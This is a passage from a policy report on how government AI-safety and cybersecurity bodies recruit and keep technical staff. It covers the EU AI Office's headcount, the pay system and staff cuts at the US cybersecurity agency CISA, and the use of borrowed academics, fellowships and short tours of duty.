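Some well-qualified people accepted the office's terms. Jan Brauner, a researcher at Oxford and the think tank RAND, was the first member of the safety unit. Simon Möller came from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz left AISI for Brussels. Two recruitment rounds in March and July 2024 brought in 27 technology specialists, according to Transformer.

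Grosse-Holz's move is the most interesting because she already had a government job testing frontier models, at a body with more money and more technical staff. Brussels could offer a role in enforcing a law, which London couldn't. But at least two members of the AI Office moved the other way, to AISI, in 2025.

These cases show that the office can build a competent team on EU terms, but not how many people turned it down or never applied. The pool of candidates is also small. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, told Transformer that sought-after European experts often move to the United States for higher pay or settle in cities such as London, Paris or Amsterdam.

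Pressure to balance the 27 nationalities shrinks the pool further. Baneth doubts that there is a fixed rule and thinks the pressure is political and unspoken. The Commission openly encourages applicants from 14 countries that are underrepresented on its staff, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, but reserves no posts for them. This encouragement may even help recruit AI specialists, since several of those countries have strong technical universities.

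### The call for 160

Pour Demain, one of the think tanks behind the November letter, recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech news item from AI Founders, reports that by September 2026 eight think tanks and dozens of experts had proposed the same number to the Commission in an open letter. In December 2024, Voss had asked for over 200 people in the safety and compliance units.

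The Commission's closest response is its proposal for 38 more posts, which it said it needed to "efficiently exercise the new enforcement tasks". If the budget passes and the office fills about 40 jobs in 2027 without losing anyone, the two enforcement units will have about 112 people. They would then need 48 more in three years to reach 160, which is possible at that pace. But the target may cover only people who supervise general-purpose models. In that case the starting number is closer to 38, and even if all 40 recruits did that work, the office would reach only about half the target.

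The office also has more to do than when it opened, because a 2026 amendment to the AI Act made it responsible for overseeing AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, as well as AI inside very large platforms and search engines.

Until it hires more people, the office has to choose what to neglect. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, told Soares that it should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned against devoting all its resources to hacking and loss of control while ignoring fundamental rights, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Voss wants the office to follow the priorities of the Commission's platform regulators. Touzet's advice best suits a team of 38, because testing one frontier model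 properly can occupy several specialists for weeks, but it would leave compliance with most of the law's other duties for models largely unchecked.

A panel of 60 outside scientists supports the office part-time. Its members serve two-year terms, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They can advise the office and run evaluations, but it still needs its own staff to decide what to test and defend the results against a company's lawyers.

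### Pay, contract length or procedure?

Pay explains the lack of senior engineers from the leading AI companies better than it explains the team's small size. Few of those engineers will accept $120,000, whatever the tax rate. But the office hired 27 technology specialists in its first two rounds and had dozens of applicants for its top scientific job. AISI has also built a much larger technical team while paying far less than industry.

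Slow procedure accounts for more of the delay. Hiring takes several months, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, told Transformer that candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. Those candidates were evidently willing to consider the salary. The long vacancies at the top also suggest slow procedure or indecision more than a lack of interest.

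But faster hiring would only fill existing posts sooner, and the number of authorized posts is probably the tightest limit on the safety team's size today. The Commission gave three quarters of the office's staff to other units, and the next 40 jobs have to wait for the 2027 budget.

The one-year contract is harder to judge. Many specialists would be willing to spend two years in government, but the Commission promises only one, which is a poor basis for moving a family to Brussels. The six-year limit hasn't affected anyone yet because the office opened in 2024. If its first technology specialists have the same kind of contract as the new recruits, any who are still there in 2030 will have to leave or find another kind of post, in the same year that the think tanks want the team to reach 160.

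## CISA: a special pay system for security experts, then deep staff cuts

CISA helps defend federal networks and critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. AI isn't its main focus, but people now use AI models to help carry out the attacks it defends against. In August 2026 federal agencies warned of an "active threat" to infrastructure from attackers using AI-generated exploit scripts, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw (Greig, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*, 2026). A researcher who can find a way into a water company's network could also judge whether an AI model can do the same, so CISA competes for staff with the bodies that test AI models.

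CISA's parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), can pay security experts far more than the General Schedule allows. The DHS pay system is the closest American example of what CAISI might do with its own.

### Seven years from law to launch

In 2012 an advisory council recommended that DHS get the same freedom over hiring and pay as the National Security Agency. Congress agreed on December 18, 2014. DHS's *Cybersecurity Talent Management System* (2021), the rule that put the law into practice, explains that the secretary can create cybersecurity posts, fill them and set their pay without following most of the usual federal rules.

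DHS formed a design team in early 2016. Nextgov's *DHS Needs a Better Grasp of Its Cyber Workforce, Watchdog Says* (2019) described the department as preparing to roll out the new system, but the rule did not take effect until November 15, 2021.

Some of the delay is understandable, because DHS lacked good data on its own workforce. About 14,000 employees worked on cybersecurity in some way, according to HSToday's *DHS Readiness at Risk Without Cybersecurity Workforce Assessment and Strategy*. They held some 50 job titles, and officials had to collect data on these employees by hand from different parts of the department.

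DHS also chose the slower option of designing a new pay system, arguing that existing federal practices focus on narrow, mostly static jobs while cybersecurity work keeps changing. It could have started from the pay system for the Pentagon's civilian intelligence staff, which was already operating under the 1996 law that Congress used as a model for the DHS law. AISI's technical allowance was much simpler.

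Designing the pay system cost about $62 million through fiscal 2021, a total supported by both the rule and FedScoop. That is more than six times CAISI's $10 million appropriation, so a small body could not afford to design its own system and would have to use one that another agency had already built.

### Paying the person instead of the post

The General Schedule sets pay by the job's grade, but the DHS system starts with the applicant's skills. The current rules, in eCFR's *Cybersecurity Talent Management System* (2021), require applicants to pass each of a set of tests. DHS can also count a prize in a federal cybersecurity competition, peer-reviewed research or a patent, which helps security researchers whose best evidence of skill is something they found or built.

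DHS uses the results to place a recruit at a work level with its own salary range. To set pay within that range, it considers the person's likely contribution and what the mission needs, and it can ignore what they earned before. It can add a supplement in cities where employers pay security experts more. Nobody gets automatic raises or extra pay for length of service, so later increases depend mainly on what the employee achieves.

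A salary can normally go as high as the vice president's pay, which is more than the $253,100 at Level I of the Executive Schedule. For exceptional people, the limit is 150% of Level I:

- $253,100 × 1.5 = $379,650

That is almost twice the General Schedule ceiling of $197,200, and about three quarters of the median Mahmood reports for software engineers at AI companies. It is also more than AISI offered its new research chief. DHS can add a signing bonus of up to 20% of salary, within a limit on total pay, if the recruit promises to stay six months to three years.

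Only people on renewable appointments of up to three years can receive the highest salaries, and the secretary or a delegate must approve each one by name. DHS can't make such an employee permanent without first lowering the salary to the normal range.

Recruits at every salary also serve three years of probation, compared with one or two in most federal jobs. Earlier government service doesn't count towards it, so an expert who moves over after ten years at another agency must still serve the full three years. The rule probably seemed harmless in 2021, when few federal employees expected mass dismissals.

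### Hires against targets

DHS hoped to make 150 offers in the first fiscal year, which ended in September 2022. By mid-August it had four new employees, according to Nextgov's *Much-hyped effort to help DHS land cyber talent* (2022). Another 17 people had accepted jobs and were going through background checks. Nextgov's *DHS cyber talent management system boasts just 80 hires* (2023) gives 21 hires for the whole year. That is the sum of those two groups, so the count may include people who had not yet started.

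The 2024 figures below come from ExecutiveGov's *DHS CIO Eric Hysen Aims to Grow Cybersecurity Hiring Program*. The final row is a later count by the DHS inspector general, the department's internal auditor, taken from FedAgent's *DHS Hiring Practices Undermine Law Enforcement Staffing Surge*.

| Date | Hired through the system | Target or offers |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | 4 | 150 offers by the end of September |
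| Fiscal year 2022 | 21 | 150 offers |
| April 2023 | About 80 | No figure |
| June 2024 | 189 | 345 offers made |
| Later count, since 2021 | "Several hundred" | 2,000 hires estimated |

By June 2024 the department had made 156 more job offers through the program than it had employees in it. Some of those candidates had presumably refused, some were still waiting for checks to finish, and a few may have joined and left. Hysen, the department's chief information officer, told Congress that DHS had taken too long to launch the program and had then hired more slowly than it expected. Government Executive's *DHS cyber hiring program got off on the wrong foot, CIO says* (2024) notes that he testified ten years after Congress authorized the program.

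The inspector general blamed the department's wider trouble hiring cybersecurity and AI staff on inconsistent practices between agencies, complex clearance requirements and the pay gap with industry. Higher salaries can't fix the first two problems.

The system fell far short of its goal of 2,000. But 189 people is more than eight times CAISI's staff, and AISI had just over 100 technical staff in 2026. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, told Congress that the system had brought in "extraordinary talent". She had an interest in defending it, and the recruits were spread across CISA, the department's technology office and the disaster agency FEMA. Still, hiring 80 good security researchers in 17 months would be a major success for a testing center.

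### Bonuses for the wrong people

Most of CISA's staff were not in the new system. To keep them, CISA had paid retention bonuses since 2015. According to MeriTalk, these were 10% for everyone in certain kinds of job and 20% to 25% for individuals with unusual skills.

CISA spent more than $138 million on these payments in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, or about $28 million a year. In September 2025 the inspector general found that CISA had not kept records of who received them, according to The Record's *DHS inspector general*. FedManager's *Money Meant to Retain Top Cyber Talent Was Misused by CISA* reports that at least 240 ineligible people in the mission support office got between $21,000 and $25,000 a year. If all 240 were paid in the same year, they received $5 million to $6 million in total, around a fifth of the program's annual cost. CISA also made $1.4 million in back payments that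 the rules didn't permit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency Wasted Federal Funds for Staffing, Watchdog Finds* (2025).

According to MeriTalk's summary, most of the money did not go where it was intended. That may be true, but the missing records make it hard to prove. Geller reported in *CISA audit sparks debate about cybersecurity pay incentives* that some CISA employees thought the audit lacked context and feared the administration would use it to end a program they considered vital. The inspector general made eight recommendations, and TechRadar's *CISA blasted by US watchdog for wasting funds* reports that seven have been implemented. The unresolved one is about recovering improper payments.

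Loose eligibility rules waste money, which matters more for a body on a small budget. A $25,000 bonus does nothing for retention if it goes to an administrator who wasn't planning to leave. The same $6 million would have raised the pay of 60 scarce specialists by $100,000 each, if the law had allowed it. But checking everyone's skills takes time and staff, as DHS had learned from its own pay system.

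### A third of the staff gone

*CISA workforce cut by nearly one-third so far* (Geller, 2025) reports that CISA had lost roughly 1,000 people by June 2025. Counts from August and September 2026 are about the same, so nearly all the loss seems to have come in the administration's first five months. Some staff were dismissed and others resigned. The figures don't show how many of those who left had come through the special pay system.

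Those recruits were vulnerable when agencies began dismissing probationary staff in early 2025. Probation lasted three years and the system had only four employees in mid-August 2022, so at most four recruits could have finished probation by then.

The administration said it was shrinking CISA because the agency had strayed from its job. The White House's fiscal 2026 budget proposal called for CISA to focus on federal networks and critical infrastructure and to stop its work on misinformation. The president also had a personal quarrel with the agency, whose first director he fired in 2020 for disputing his claims of election fraud.

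CISA is now trying to refill its core teams. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, named the cybersecurity, infrastructure security and emergency communications divisions among his hiring priorities, as Smalley reported in *CISA head says agency must change quickly* (2026). The losses evidently went well beyond offices whose work the government opposed, which it could reasonably close.

### Rehiring while the budget shrinks

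In March 2026 Andersen planned to hire about 300 people. In late June Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin promised to refill about 600 jobs and said the agency was "about half-staffed from what we need to be". The most recent figure available, from September, is about 250 people who had passed screening and were waiting for security clearances.

If the 1,000 people CISA lost were nearly a third of its staff, it began 2025 with a little over 3,000 employees and was left with a little over 2,000. The 250 recruits would replace a quarter of those it lost. Taken literally, Mullin's description of CISA as "half-staffed" means it needs over 4,000 people, more than it had before the cuts.

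The administration's fiscal 2027 budget instead proposes eliminating nearly 900 more positions and cutting more than $700 million, according to Greig. Some of those positions may already be vacant, and Congress may reject the cuts. But the proposal could still deter experts with offers from CISA, who would start work on probation.

Because its resources are limited, CISA now prefers people who know infrastructure security broadly over specialists in one industry, Geller reported in *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers* (2026). "I need people that can pivot from day to day," Andersen told reporters. This is sensible for an agency with too few people to cover every industry, but it makes little use of a pay system built to reward rare skills. Evaluation bodies depend on rare skills, so they can't easily hire this way.

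### What a clearance queue costs

Geller, in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (2026), described CISA as preparing to bring in the 250 people to rebuild core teams. They had already been through the slow parts of hiring that a better advert or a faster manager could improve, but they cannot start work or draw a CISA salary until their clearances come through.

Neither CISA nor DHS has said how many candidates drop out at this stage, but a simple example shows how much the wait could matter. Suppose 5% of those still waiting take another job each month:

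- After three months, 250 × 0.95³ = about 214 people remain
- After six months, 250 × 0.95⁶ = about 184 people remain

If recruits had to wait three more months, CISA would lose 30 of them and have to start again with new applicants. This would probably be worse than losing 30 average recruits, because the people with the most valuable skills get the most offers while they wait.

Higher pay might persuade some recruits to wait, but it doesn't help someone who has already resigned and needs an income now. The special pay system had the same delays in its first year, when 17 of the 21 people who had accepted jobs were still in background checks.

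As a partial remedy, DHS officials can let a candidate start work before the background investigation is finished, a process that GAO has reviewed. Starting early works best where there is unclassified work to do in the meantime, as at AISI. DHS could also make its own agencies accept each other's clearances, which they don't do consistently.

An official at the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which handles most federal background investigations, said that AI can cut some parts of the process from months to hours (DiMolfetta, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, 2026). But three months later, CISA still had roughly 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*, 2026).

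### Effects on CISA's work

Industry leaders and state and local officials told one senator that CISA had become less responsive and that staff turnover had disrupted its services. CISA also lost David Stern, the driving force behind a program that warns organizations about ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays. Losing one person in a role like his can damage a program more than losing several administrators.

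Nobody has measured the overall effect of the cuts. In August, Democratic lawmakers asked GAO to examine it, and GAO was still deciding whether to do so. In September, three House Democrats introduced a bill that would require CISA to assess whether it still has the people and skills it needs, including for risks from AI, as Starks reported in *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce* (2026). The sponsors oppose the cuts, but the assessment would be useful to CISA whatever the result.

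CISA has also had a marginal role in the government's work on AI. IFP noted that the agency lacked access to Anthropic's Mythos for weeks after the model's release. In October 2026, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society groups. Geller wrote in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026) that CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the project.

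CISA already does much of that coordination. A task force without CISA has to look elsewhere for people who understand infrastructure security and build new relationships with companies that CISA's staff have known for years. Both are harder now that so many experienced people have left government.

Staff numbers don't explain all of this, because a company decides who gets early access to its model and a president decides which agencies join a task force. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told Starks in *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?* (2026) that there was "no appetite at the White House" even to mention CISA to the president. CISA might have been left out even with a full staff, but the cause hardly matters for recruitment, because a researcher who wants to work on frontier AI will notice that the agency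 is missing from the main project.

### Good pay in an unstable job

CISA has had no Senate-confirmed director since Easterly left in January 2025. One acting director lost the job in February 2026 after a series of scandals, and Andersen took over that month. The president's nominee withdrew in April. Andersen has support from both parties, but the law limits how long he can serve as acting director. In early November that time was running out, and the White House had not named anyone else.

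Even so, John Zangardi, a former DHS chief information officer, told Starks that morale had recovered under Andersen. His account and the 250 people in the queue suggest that instability doesn't drive everyone away. Some may have come for the mission, and others may have had fewer choices in a weak job market. The numbers don't show whether they are as skilled as the people who left.

The years before 2025 are the better test of whether higher pay helps hiring, because jobs at CISA were still fairly secure. DHS could offer salaries well above the General Schedule, but it hired only 189 people in about two and a half years. High pay was evidently not enough while testing and background checks remained slow. This supports rebuilding.tech's emphasis on the hiring process more than Mahmood's emphasis on pay, though some of those 189 would probably not have joined for an ordinary federal salary.

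The cuts provide much less evidence about pay. Dismissals, resignation offers, a hiring freeze, White House hostility and leadership changes all came within months of each other, and a higher salary can't protect anyone from dismissal. DHS could still learn something by comparing voluntary departures among staff in the special pay system, staff who received retention bonuses and everyone else, but missing payment records will make the comparison difficult for the bonus group.

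## Borrowed staff and fellowships paid for by outside organisations

A specialist who joins CISA or CAISI usually gives up a secure job for an insecure one. They can avoid this if a university or nonprofit continues to employ them and lends them to the agency for a year or two. If the agency cuts staff or changes direction, the specialist returns to their old job. AISI takes some people on secondment in this way, and US agencies can do so under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA).

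Congress wrote the act mainly so that federal experts could help states and cities. But *Governing by Assignment* (2024), a Stanford Law School study by Cui, Ho and colleagues, found that after 1975 agencies used it mostly to bring academics into the federal government.

### Arranging an IPA assignment

eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006) lists the employers that can lend staff under the act: state, local and tribal governments, accredited colleges and universities, federally funded research centers, and certain nonprofits. Companies are not eligible. A nonprofit qualifies if one of its main functions is to provide research, advice, education or similar services to governments or universities. The specialist must have worked for the employer for at least 90 days in a career position, which excludes graduate students and teaching assistants.

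This leaves out the engineers CAISI most wants, because they work for AI companies. But someone who left OpenAI for a university laboratory could go on loan to CAISI about three months later.

The steps below come from the regulation and the Partnership for Public Service's *IPA Agency and Candidate Guidebook* (2024), which draws on a program the organization ran from 2021 to 2023.

1. A manager finds a candidate, usually through personal contacts. There is no USAJOBS announcement, ranking or veterans' preference.
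2. If the home institution (the employer lending the person) is a nonprofit new to the scheme, the agency checks its founding documents and tax status and certifies it. An agency can also accept another agency's certification.
3. The manager drafts an agreement that sets out the duties, dates, supervisor and division of costs.
4. The candidate, the home institution and an agency official sign it. The agency's human resources, finance and ethics offices also have to approve.
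5. The assignment lasts up to two years, and the parties can extend it for up to two more. After four continuous years the person must return to the home institution for at least 12 months.

Arranging an Intergovernmental Personnel Act assignment is much simpler than making an ordinary federal hire, but still takes several signatures. The Partnership describes a single document that passes from office to office. The US Geological Survey saves some time by having its ethics and human resources staff review the draft together, according to its *Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) Mobility Program Guidance*. An assignee who needs a security clearance has to wait for it like anyone else.

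Most assignees come on a "detail", remaining employees of their home institution and keeping its salary and benefits. The agency can instead give them a temporary federal appointment, but this puts them on the General Schedule, normally at the lowest step of the grade. A detail is usually far better for an AI researcher, because a professor who earns $250,000 keeps that salary, while the General Schedule stops at $197,200. The agency may also be able to make up any consulting income the professor has to give up during the assignment.

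Some foreign researchers can also join an agency on detail. USGS, for example, applies citizenship requirements only to assignees it appoints. Cui and colleagues recommend that agencies borrow more technical experts who live in the United States on temporary visas. This arrangement would mostly suit unclassified work.

The agency or the home institution can end an assignment at any time, with 30 days' notice where possible. The assignment also ends automatically if the assignee stops working for the home institution. An assignee therefore has even less job security in government than a new federal employee on probation, but has another job to go back to.

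### What a $250,000 researcher costs the agency

The agency and the home institution negotiate who pays, and the agency can reimburse all, some or none of the salary, benefits, travel and relocation costs. In principle, whichever side gains more from the assignment pays more, and the Partnership assumes this is normally the side that requested it.

Under IFP's cost model, CAISI's $10 million budget pays for about 22 ordinary employees at $454,000 each. That figure includes about $69,000 a person for computing and outside contracts. If CAISI borrowed five researchers who each earn $250,000, it would probably have to spend that $69,000 on each of them too.

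| | Home institution pays all the salary | Home institution pays half | Home institution pays none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary CAISI reimburses, per person | $0 | $125,000 | $250,000 |
| Cost per person with computing and contracts | $69,000 | $194,000 | $319,000 |
| Cost of all five | $347,000 | $972,000 | $1.6 million |
| Ordinary posts CAISI gives up | 0.8 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Total people, including the five | About 26 | About 25 | 23 or 24 |

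Five researchers paid by their home institutions would enlarge CAISI by almost a fifth. If CAISI pays their full salaries, its net gain is only one or two people. If it also reimburses benefits worth 30% of salary, the five cost nearly $2 million and the net gain is less than one person. The main advantage is then that CAISI can legally have staff who earn more than the General Schedule allows.

A small agency shouldn't plan on free researchers. According to the Partnership, agreements in which the agency reimburses nothing are "exceptionally rare". Cui and colleagues write that many academics come without reimbursement or with shared costs, but they are describing research projects, often part-time. A professor may accept a few hours a week in exchange for access to government data. A university gives up much more when it lends a professor for two years to test models for hacking skills,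 and it also has to find someone to teach the professor's courses.

Assignees can still be cheaper than contractors. GSA reimburses senior academics on its evaluation projects at $175,000 a year ($88 an hour) and junior ones at $125,000 ($62 an hour). It told Cui and colleagues that contractors doing similar work cost an average of $239 an hour. The real saving is smaller than these rates suggest, because a contractor's rate also covers overhead and unbilled time, but the gap is large enough that the academics are probably still cheaper.

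The Energy Department's national laboratories are an obvious source of staff for CAISI because they employ nuclear and biological experts and run some of the world's largest computers. But the Department of Energy's *PF 2026-13 Contractor Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) and Detail Assignments Approval* (2025) requires the energy secretary to approve any staff loan to another agency if the laboratory pays more than 20% of the cost. For an expert who costs $250,000, the laboratory could contribute $50,000 without the secretary's approval, and CAISI would have to cover the other $200,000. The secretary must also approve every loan to the White House or Congress, regardless of its length or who pays.

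### How much agencies rely on borrowed staff

Nobody publishes a complete count of IPA assignments. OPM has left day-to-day oversight to the agencies since the 1990s. When GAO recommended in 2022 that OPM collect better data, OPM objected that this would burden agencies and discourage them from using the program. Cui and colleagues therefore drew on budget documents, inspectors' reports, interviews with officials and records of more than 170 assignments that agencies released under freedom of information law. Their sample can show what assignees do, but not how many there are across the government.

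At the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, assignees filled 12.3% of full-time equivalent posts in 2022, and their number had nearly doubled since 1999. At DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, about half the staff are on temporary rotation through the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA). With 22 staff, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have about three assignees at NSF's rate and about 11 at DARPA's.

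NSF and DARPA mostly choose and manage research that other people carry out, which a scientist who knows the field can do well after a few months. CAISI's staff have to build and run the tests themselves. If CAISI replaced half of them every few years, it would struggle to compare one year's results with the next, so three assignees is a more sensible number than 11.

Agencies have also used assignees to start teams and programs before Congress funds them. The Obama administration's behavioral science team began entirely with borrowed staff, as did much of ARPA-H, an agency that funds speculative medical research. A new AI testing team could begin the same way and use its first results to support a request for permanent posts.

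In AI, agencies have mostly borrowed leaders and advisers. Lynne Parker was on an IPA assignment when she headed the White House's National AI Initiative Office. The Department of Veterans Affairs apparently also used an IPA assignment for its first director of AI, who was still a professor. Neither job involved testing frontier models. Cui and colleagues suggest that academics could also advise agencies on buying AI products, because officials often don't know enough to tell a good product from a useless one. CAISI already gives GSA some of this advice, so borrowed academics could take over work that CAISI's own evaluators would otherwise do.

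CAISI borrowed staff in its first year, though not necessarily under the IPA. Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist, became a senior adviser while on public service leave. A university program helped make this possible, according to Stanford Impact Labs' *Stanford's Rob Reich to Serve as Senior Advisor*. His role was to advise the institute and lead its work with civil society groups. Conrad Stosz came from the White House budget office on a temporary assignment in April 2024 and took a permanent job as head of policy four months later, MeriTalk reported. A temporary assignment like this lets both sides find out whether the job suits the person before anyone resigns.

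### Ethics rules and limits on duties

The conflict-of-interest laws for federal employees also apply to assignees. Assignees must also stay out of matters that affect their home institution's finances, unless they get a waiver or an exemption applies. For example, a researcher on loan from an AI testing nonprofit could help CAISI design a hacking test, but couldn't help decide whether the nonprofit gets a contract to run it.

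Inspectors have found agencies careless about conflicts of interest among borrowed staff. In the 1990s a manager on loan to the Pentagon from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory directed $40.8 million of procurement, of which about $11 million went to Livermore. His office sought a waiver only after he had started work. From 2011 to 2014 the housing department put a borrowed employee in charge of writing rules for public housing bodies while she was deputy director of a nonprofit that represented them. Neither case involved AI, but similar overlaps are likely in that field because the people who know how to test models work for the same few organizations that CAISI might hire or fund.

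Under an exemption, a professor on leave to serve full-time can usually work on general rules that affect all universities, including their own. Many academics prefer to serve part-time, but part-time assignees don't qualify because they aren't on leave.

Assignees whose pay is at least 86.5% of Level II of the Executive Schedule, about $197,000 in 2026, can also fall under the rules for former senior officials, which bar them from representing anyone before their old agency for a year after leaving. A researcher whose $250,000 salary CAISI reimburses in full is well over that threshold. The restriction would hardly matter to a professor who goes back to teaching, but someone returning to a nonprofit that regularly negotiates with CAISI would have to leave those negotiations to colleagues.

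Agencies disagree about how much authority assignees can have. USGS lets them supervise federal employees, while the housing department doesn't. OPM lets assignees on detail lead a project and hand out work, but not write an employee's annual review. According to the Partnership, they also can't sign official documents or issue policies. These limits don't prevent a borrowed evaluator from testing a model, but someone on the permanent staff would have to approve the report.

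Cui and colleagues examined three possible legal objections to borrowed staff:

- Federal policy reserves "inherently governmental" functions, such as setting agency policy, for government employees. Cui and colleagues think assignees are close enough to employees that the limit doesn't apply. The Pentagon's inspector general thought otherwise in the 1990s, but a federal supervisor who makes the final decisions removes the problem.
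- The Constitution requires formal appointment of "officers", who hold continuing positions and exercise significant authority. Most assignees don't fit that description. For the few who might, a department head can approve the assignment personally.
- A 2022 court ruling against the funding of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau raised doubts about paying for government work with money that Congress hasn't appropriated. The Supreme Court overturned the ruling in May 2024, so this is now a much weaker objection.

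The legal risk therefore grows with seniority. An engineer who runs tests under supervision raises few of these questions, but a borrowed director would raise nearly all of them.

### Fellowships

A manager who wants an IPA assignee has to know whom to ask. Fellowship programs find candidates by advertising, then select among them and introduce them to agencies or congressional offices.

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) began placing scientists in Congress in 1973 and later expanded to federal agencies. Most of its fellows have doctorates, and a fellowship normally lasts a year. Scientific societies pay most of the fellows who go to Congress. Agencies generally pay for their own, which avoids questions about donors but doesn't save the agency money. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flexible Hiring Options for Federal Managers* (2023) presents the program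 alongside Schedule A(r), a hiring authority for fellowships that lets an agency appoint a fellow for up to four years without the usual competitive hiring process.

TechCongress has placed engineers and other technologists in congressional offices since 2016. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, places people in agencies, Congress and think tanks, with a focus on AI and biotechnology. Both rely heavily on donations, so host offices pay little or nothing for a specialist.

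Fellows in Congress write briefings, prepare hearings and help draft bills. Few fellows do the work of a CAISI evaluator, but the congressional work can still matter a great deal to CAISI, whose budget and legal basis depend on Congress. A year in a Senate office is also a low-risk way for a security researcher to find out whether government work suits them. When the year ends, however, the office has no civil service job to offer, and a fellow who wants to join CAISI must apply like anyone else.

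### Do donors gain influence over policy?

In December 2022 Politico reported that Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was helping to fund dozens of jobs in the Biden administration, and described this as a way to influence AI policy. Schmidt had large investments in technology companies. Some of the staff were on assignments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA). In January 2023 Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, opened a review of how agencies used the IPA and demanded full transparency. Schmidt's philanthropic organization had already answered similar criticism of its support for the White House science office, calling the office "chronically underfunded" and pointing out that several nonprofits had pooled money for the fellowships.

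In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was paying for Horizon fellows who worked on AI at the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, the State Department and two important congressional committees. The foundation, financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became Horizon's first group.

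Critics thought the fellows would draw attention to speculative catastrophes and away from present harms such as discrimination. Some people who worry about catastrophe support strict licensing of advanced models, and critics feared this would protect the leading companies from competition. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic.

In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had also helped pay for a group of AI fellows whom AAAS placed in Senate offices. Companies that Congress might regulate have a more direct financial interest than a foundation does, so it would be odd to object only to the foundation's funding.

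Horizon says its donors have no say in who becomes a fellow or where they work, and that host offices choose for themselves. This guards against a donor who wants to place a particular person in a particular office, but it does less to limit donors' influence over which subjects offices have specialists in. An office that can get a free specialist in AI risk but would have to pay for one in housing will probably end up better informed about AI risk, even if no donor gives instructions. The host also chooses from candidates the program has already selected, so if the program prefers people with certain views, the host's choice won't correct for it.

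Other arrangements give donors more control. When the Partnership ran its own exchange program, foundations could fund assignments on issues that matched their goals. Most sent the money through an intermediary, which recruited candidates, took a fee and passed the rest to the home institution. Some foundations referred their own candidates to the intermediary. The Partnership also describes a simpler route in which a foundation picks a person, guarantees the funding and leaves the home institution to arrange the assignment. The agency still has to agree, but if it has no money, it may not look very hard for a better candidate.

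Politico's reporting established who paid and where the fellows worked. It did not show that a donor had dictated a policy or that a fellow had changed one on a donor's behalf. This is only limited evidence in the programs' favor, because influence over which subjects an office takes seriously would leave little trace. The defenders' strongest argument is that an office without a fellow might have no AI expert, or might rely on company lobbyists for technical explanations. Cui and colleagues call borrowing staff "vastly superior to not governing at all".

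More disclosure would help settle the argument. Cui and colleagues propose that OPM publish a yearly count of assignees and how agencies share their costs, along with the names, home institutions and pay arrangements of senior assignees. They don't want these details published for every junior data scientist, because too much paperwork would destroy the speed that makes the IPA useful. For donor-funded staff, the list should also name the original donor. Otherwise, an entry for someone whose salary a foundation pays through an intermediary would show only a university or nonprofit.

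### Turnover and dependence on a few donors

Borrowed staff leave as they become most useful. If an evaluator needs three months to learn CAISI's systems and spends the last three handing over work, a two-year assignment provides about 18 months of full output, and a one-year fellowship provides only six. At that rate, five two-year assignees do less work than four equally skilled permanent employees.

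Turnover also has advantages. NSF rotates its scientists to bring in new ideas, and AI changes faster than most fields it funds. An assignee who spent the past year attacking the newest models may know more than an employee who has been in government for five years. When assignees leave, an agency loses least if they have built tests and software that permanent staff can run, and most if one of them was the only person who understood a test.

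Dependence on a few funders is harder to protect against. A few foundations pay for much of the independent work on AI risk, and they fund many of the organizations that might lend people to CAISI. If one foundation changed its priorities, several assignees could lose their funding at once. An assignment can't continue if the home institution lays the person off, so CAISI could lose an evaluator because of a decision by a foundation it has no relationship with. The proposed NIST Foundation could spread the risk by attracting other donors, but it would face the same questions about influence.

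Political support is uncertain too. Open Philanthropy has close ties to effective altruism, the movement that made some NIST staff wary of Christiano. After Burns's removal, donor-funded researchers might wonder whether the White House would object to whoever pays their salary, and the agency can end an IPA assignment simply by requesting it. CAISI would therefore be wise to keep at least one permanent employee on every important test and use donor-funded researchers for work it could do without.

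## Short tours for engineers: the AI talent surge and the US Tech Force

A researcher on an IPA assignment can lose the job when an outside employer or funder changes its plans. An agency avoids that risk by hiring the specialist directly for a tour of duty, a fixed term of typically one to four years. Two recent US programs have tried this across the government. President Biden's AI talent surge took on just over 250 people in its first year, and the Trump administration's US Tech Force had about 500 at work by November 2026.

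### The talent surge of 2023 and 2024

Biden ordered the surge on October 30, 2023, in his executive order on AI. OPM then gave agencies two ways to hire without the usual competition. The first was direct-hire authority, which agencies used for about 30% of their AI job announcements over the next few months, according to the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024). The second was a Schedule A authority, which let agencies hire temporary staff for up to four years.

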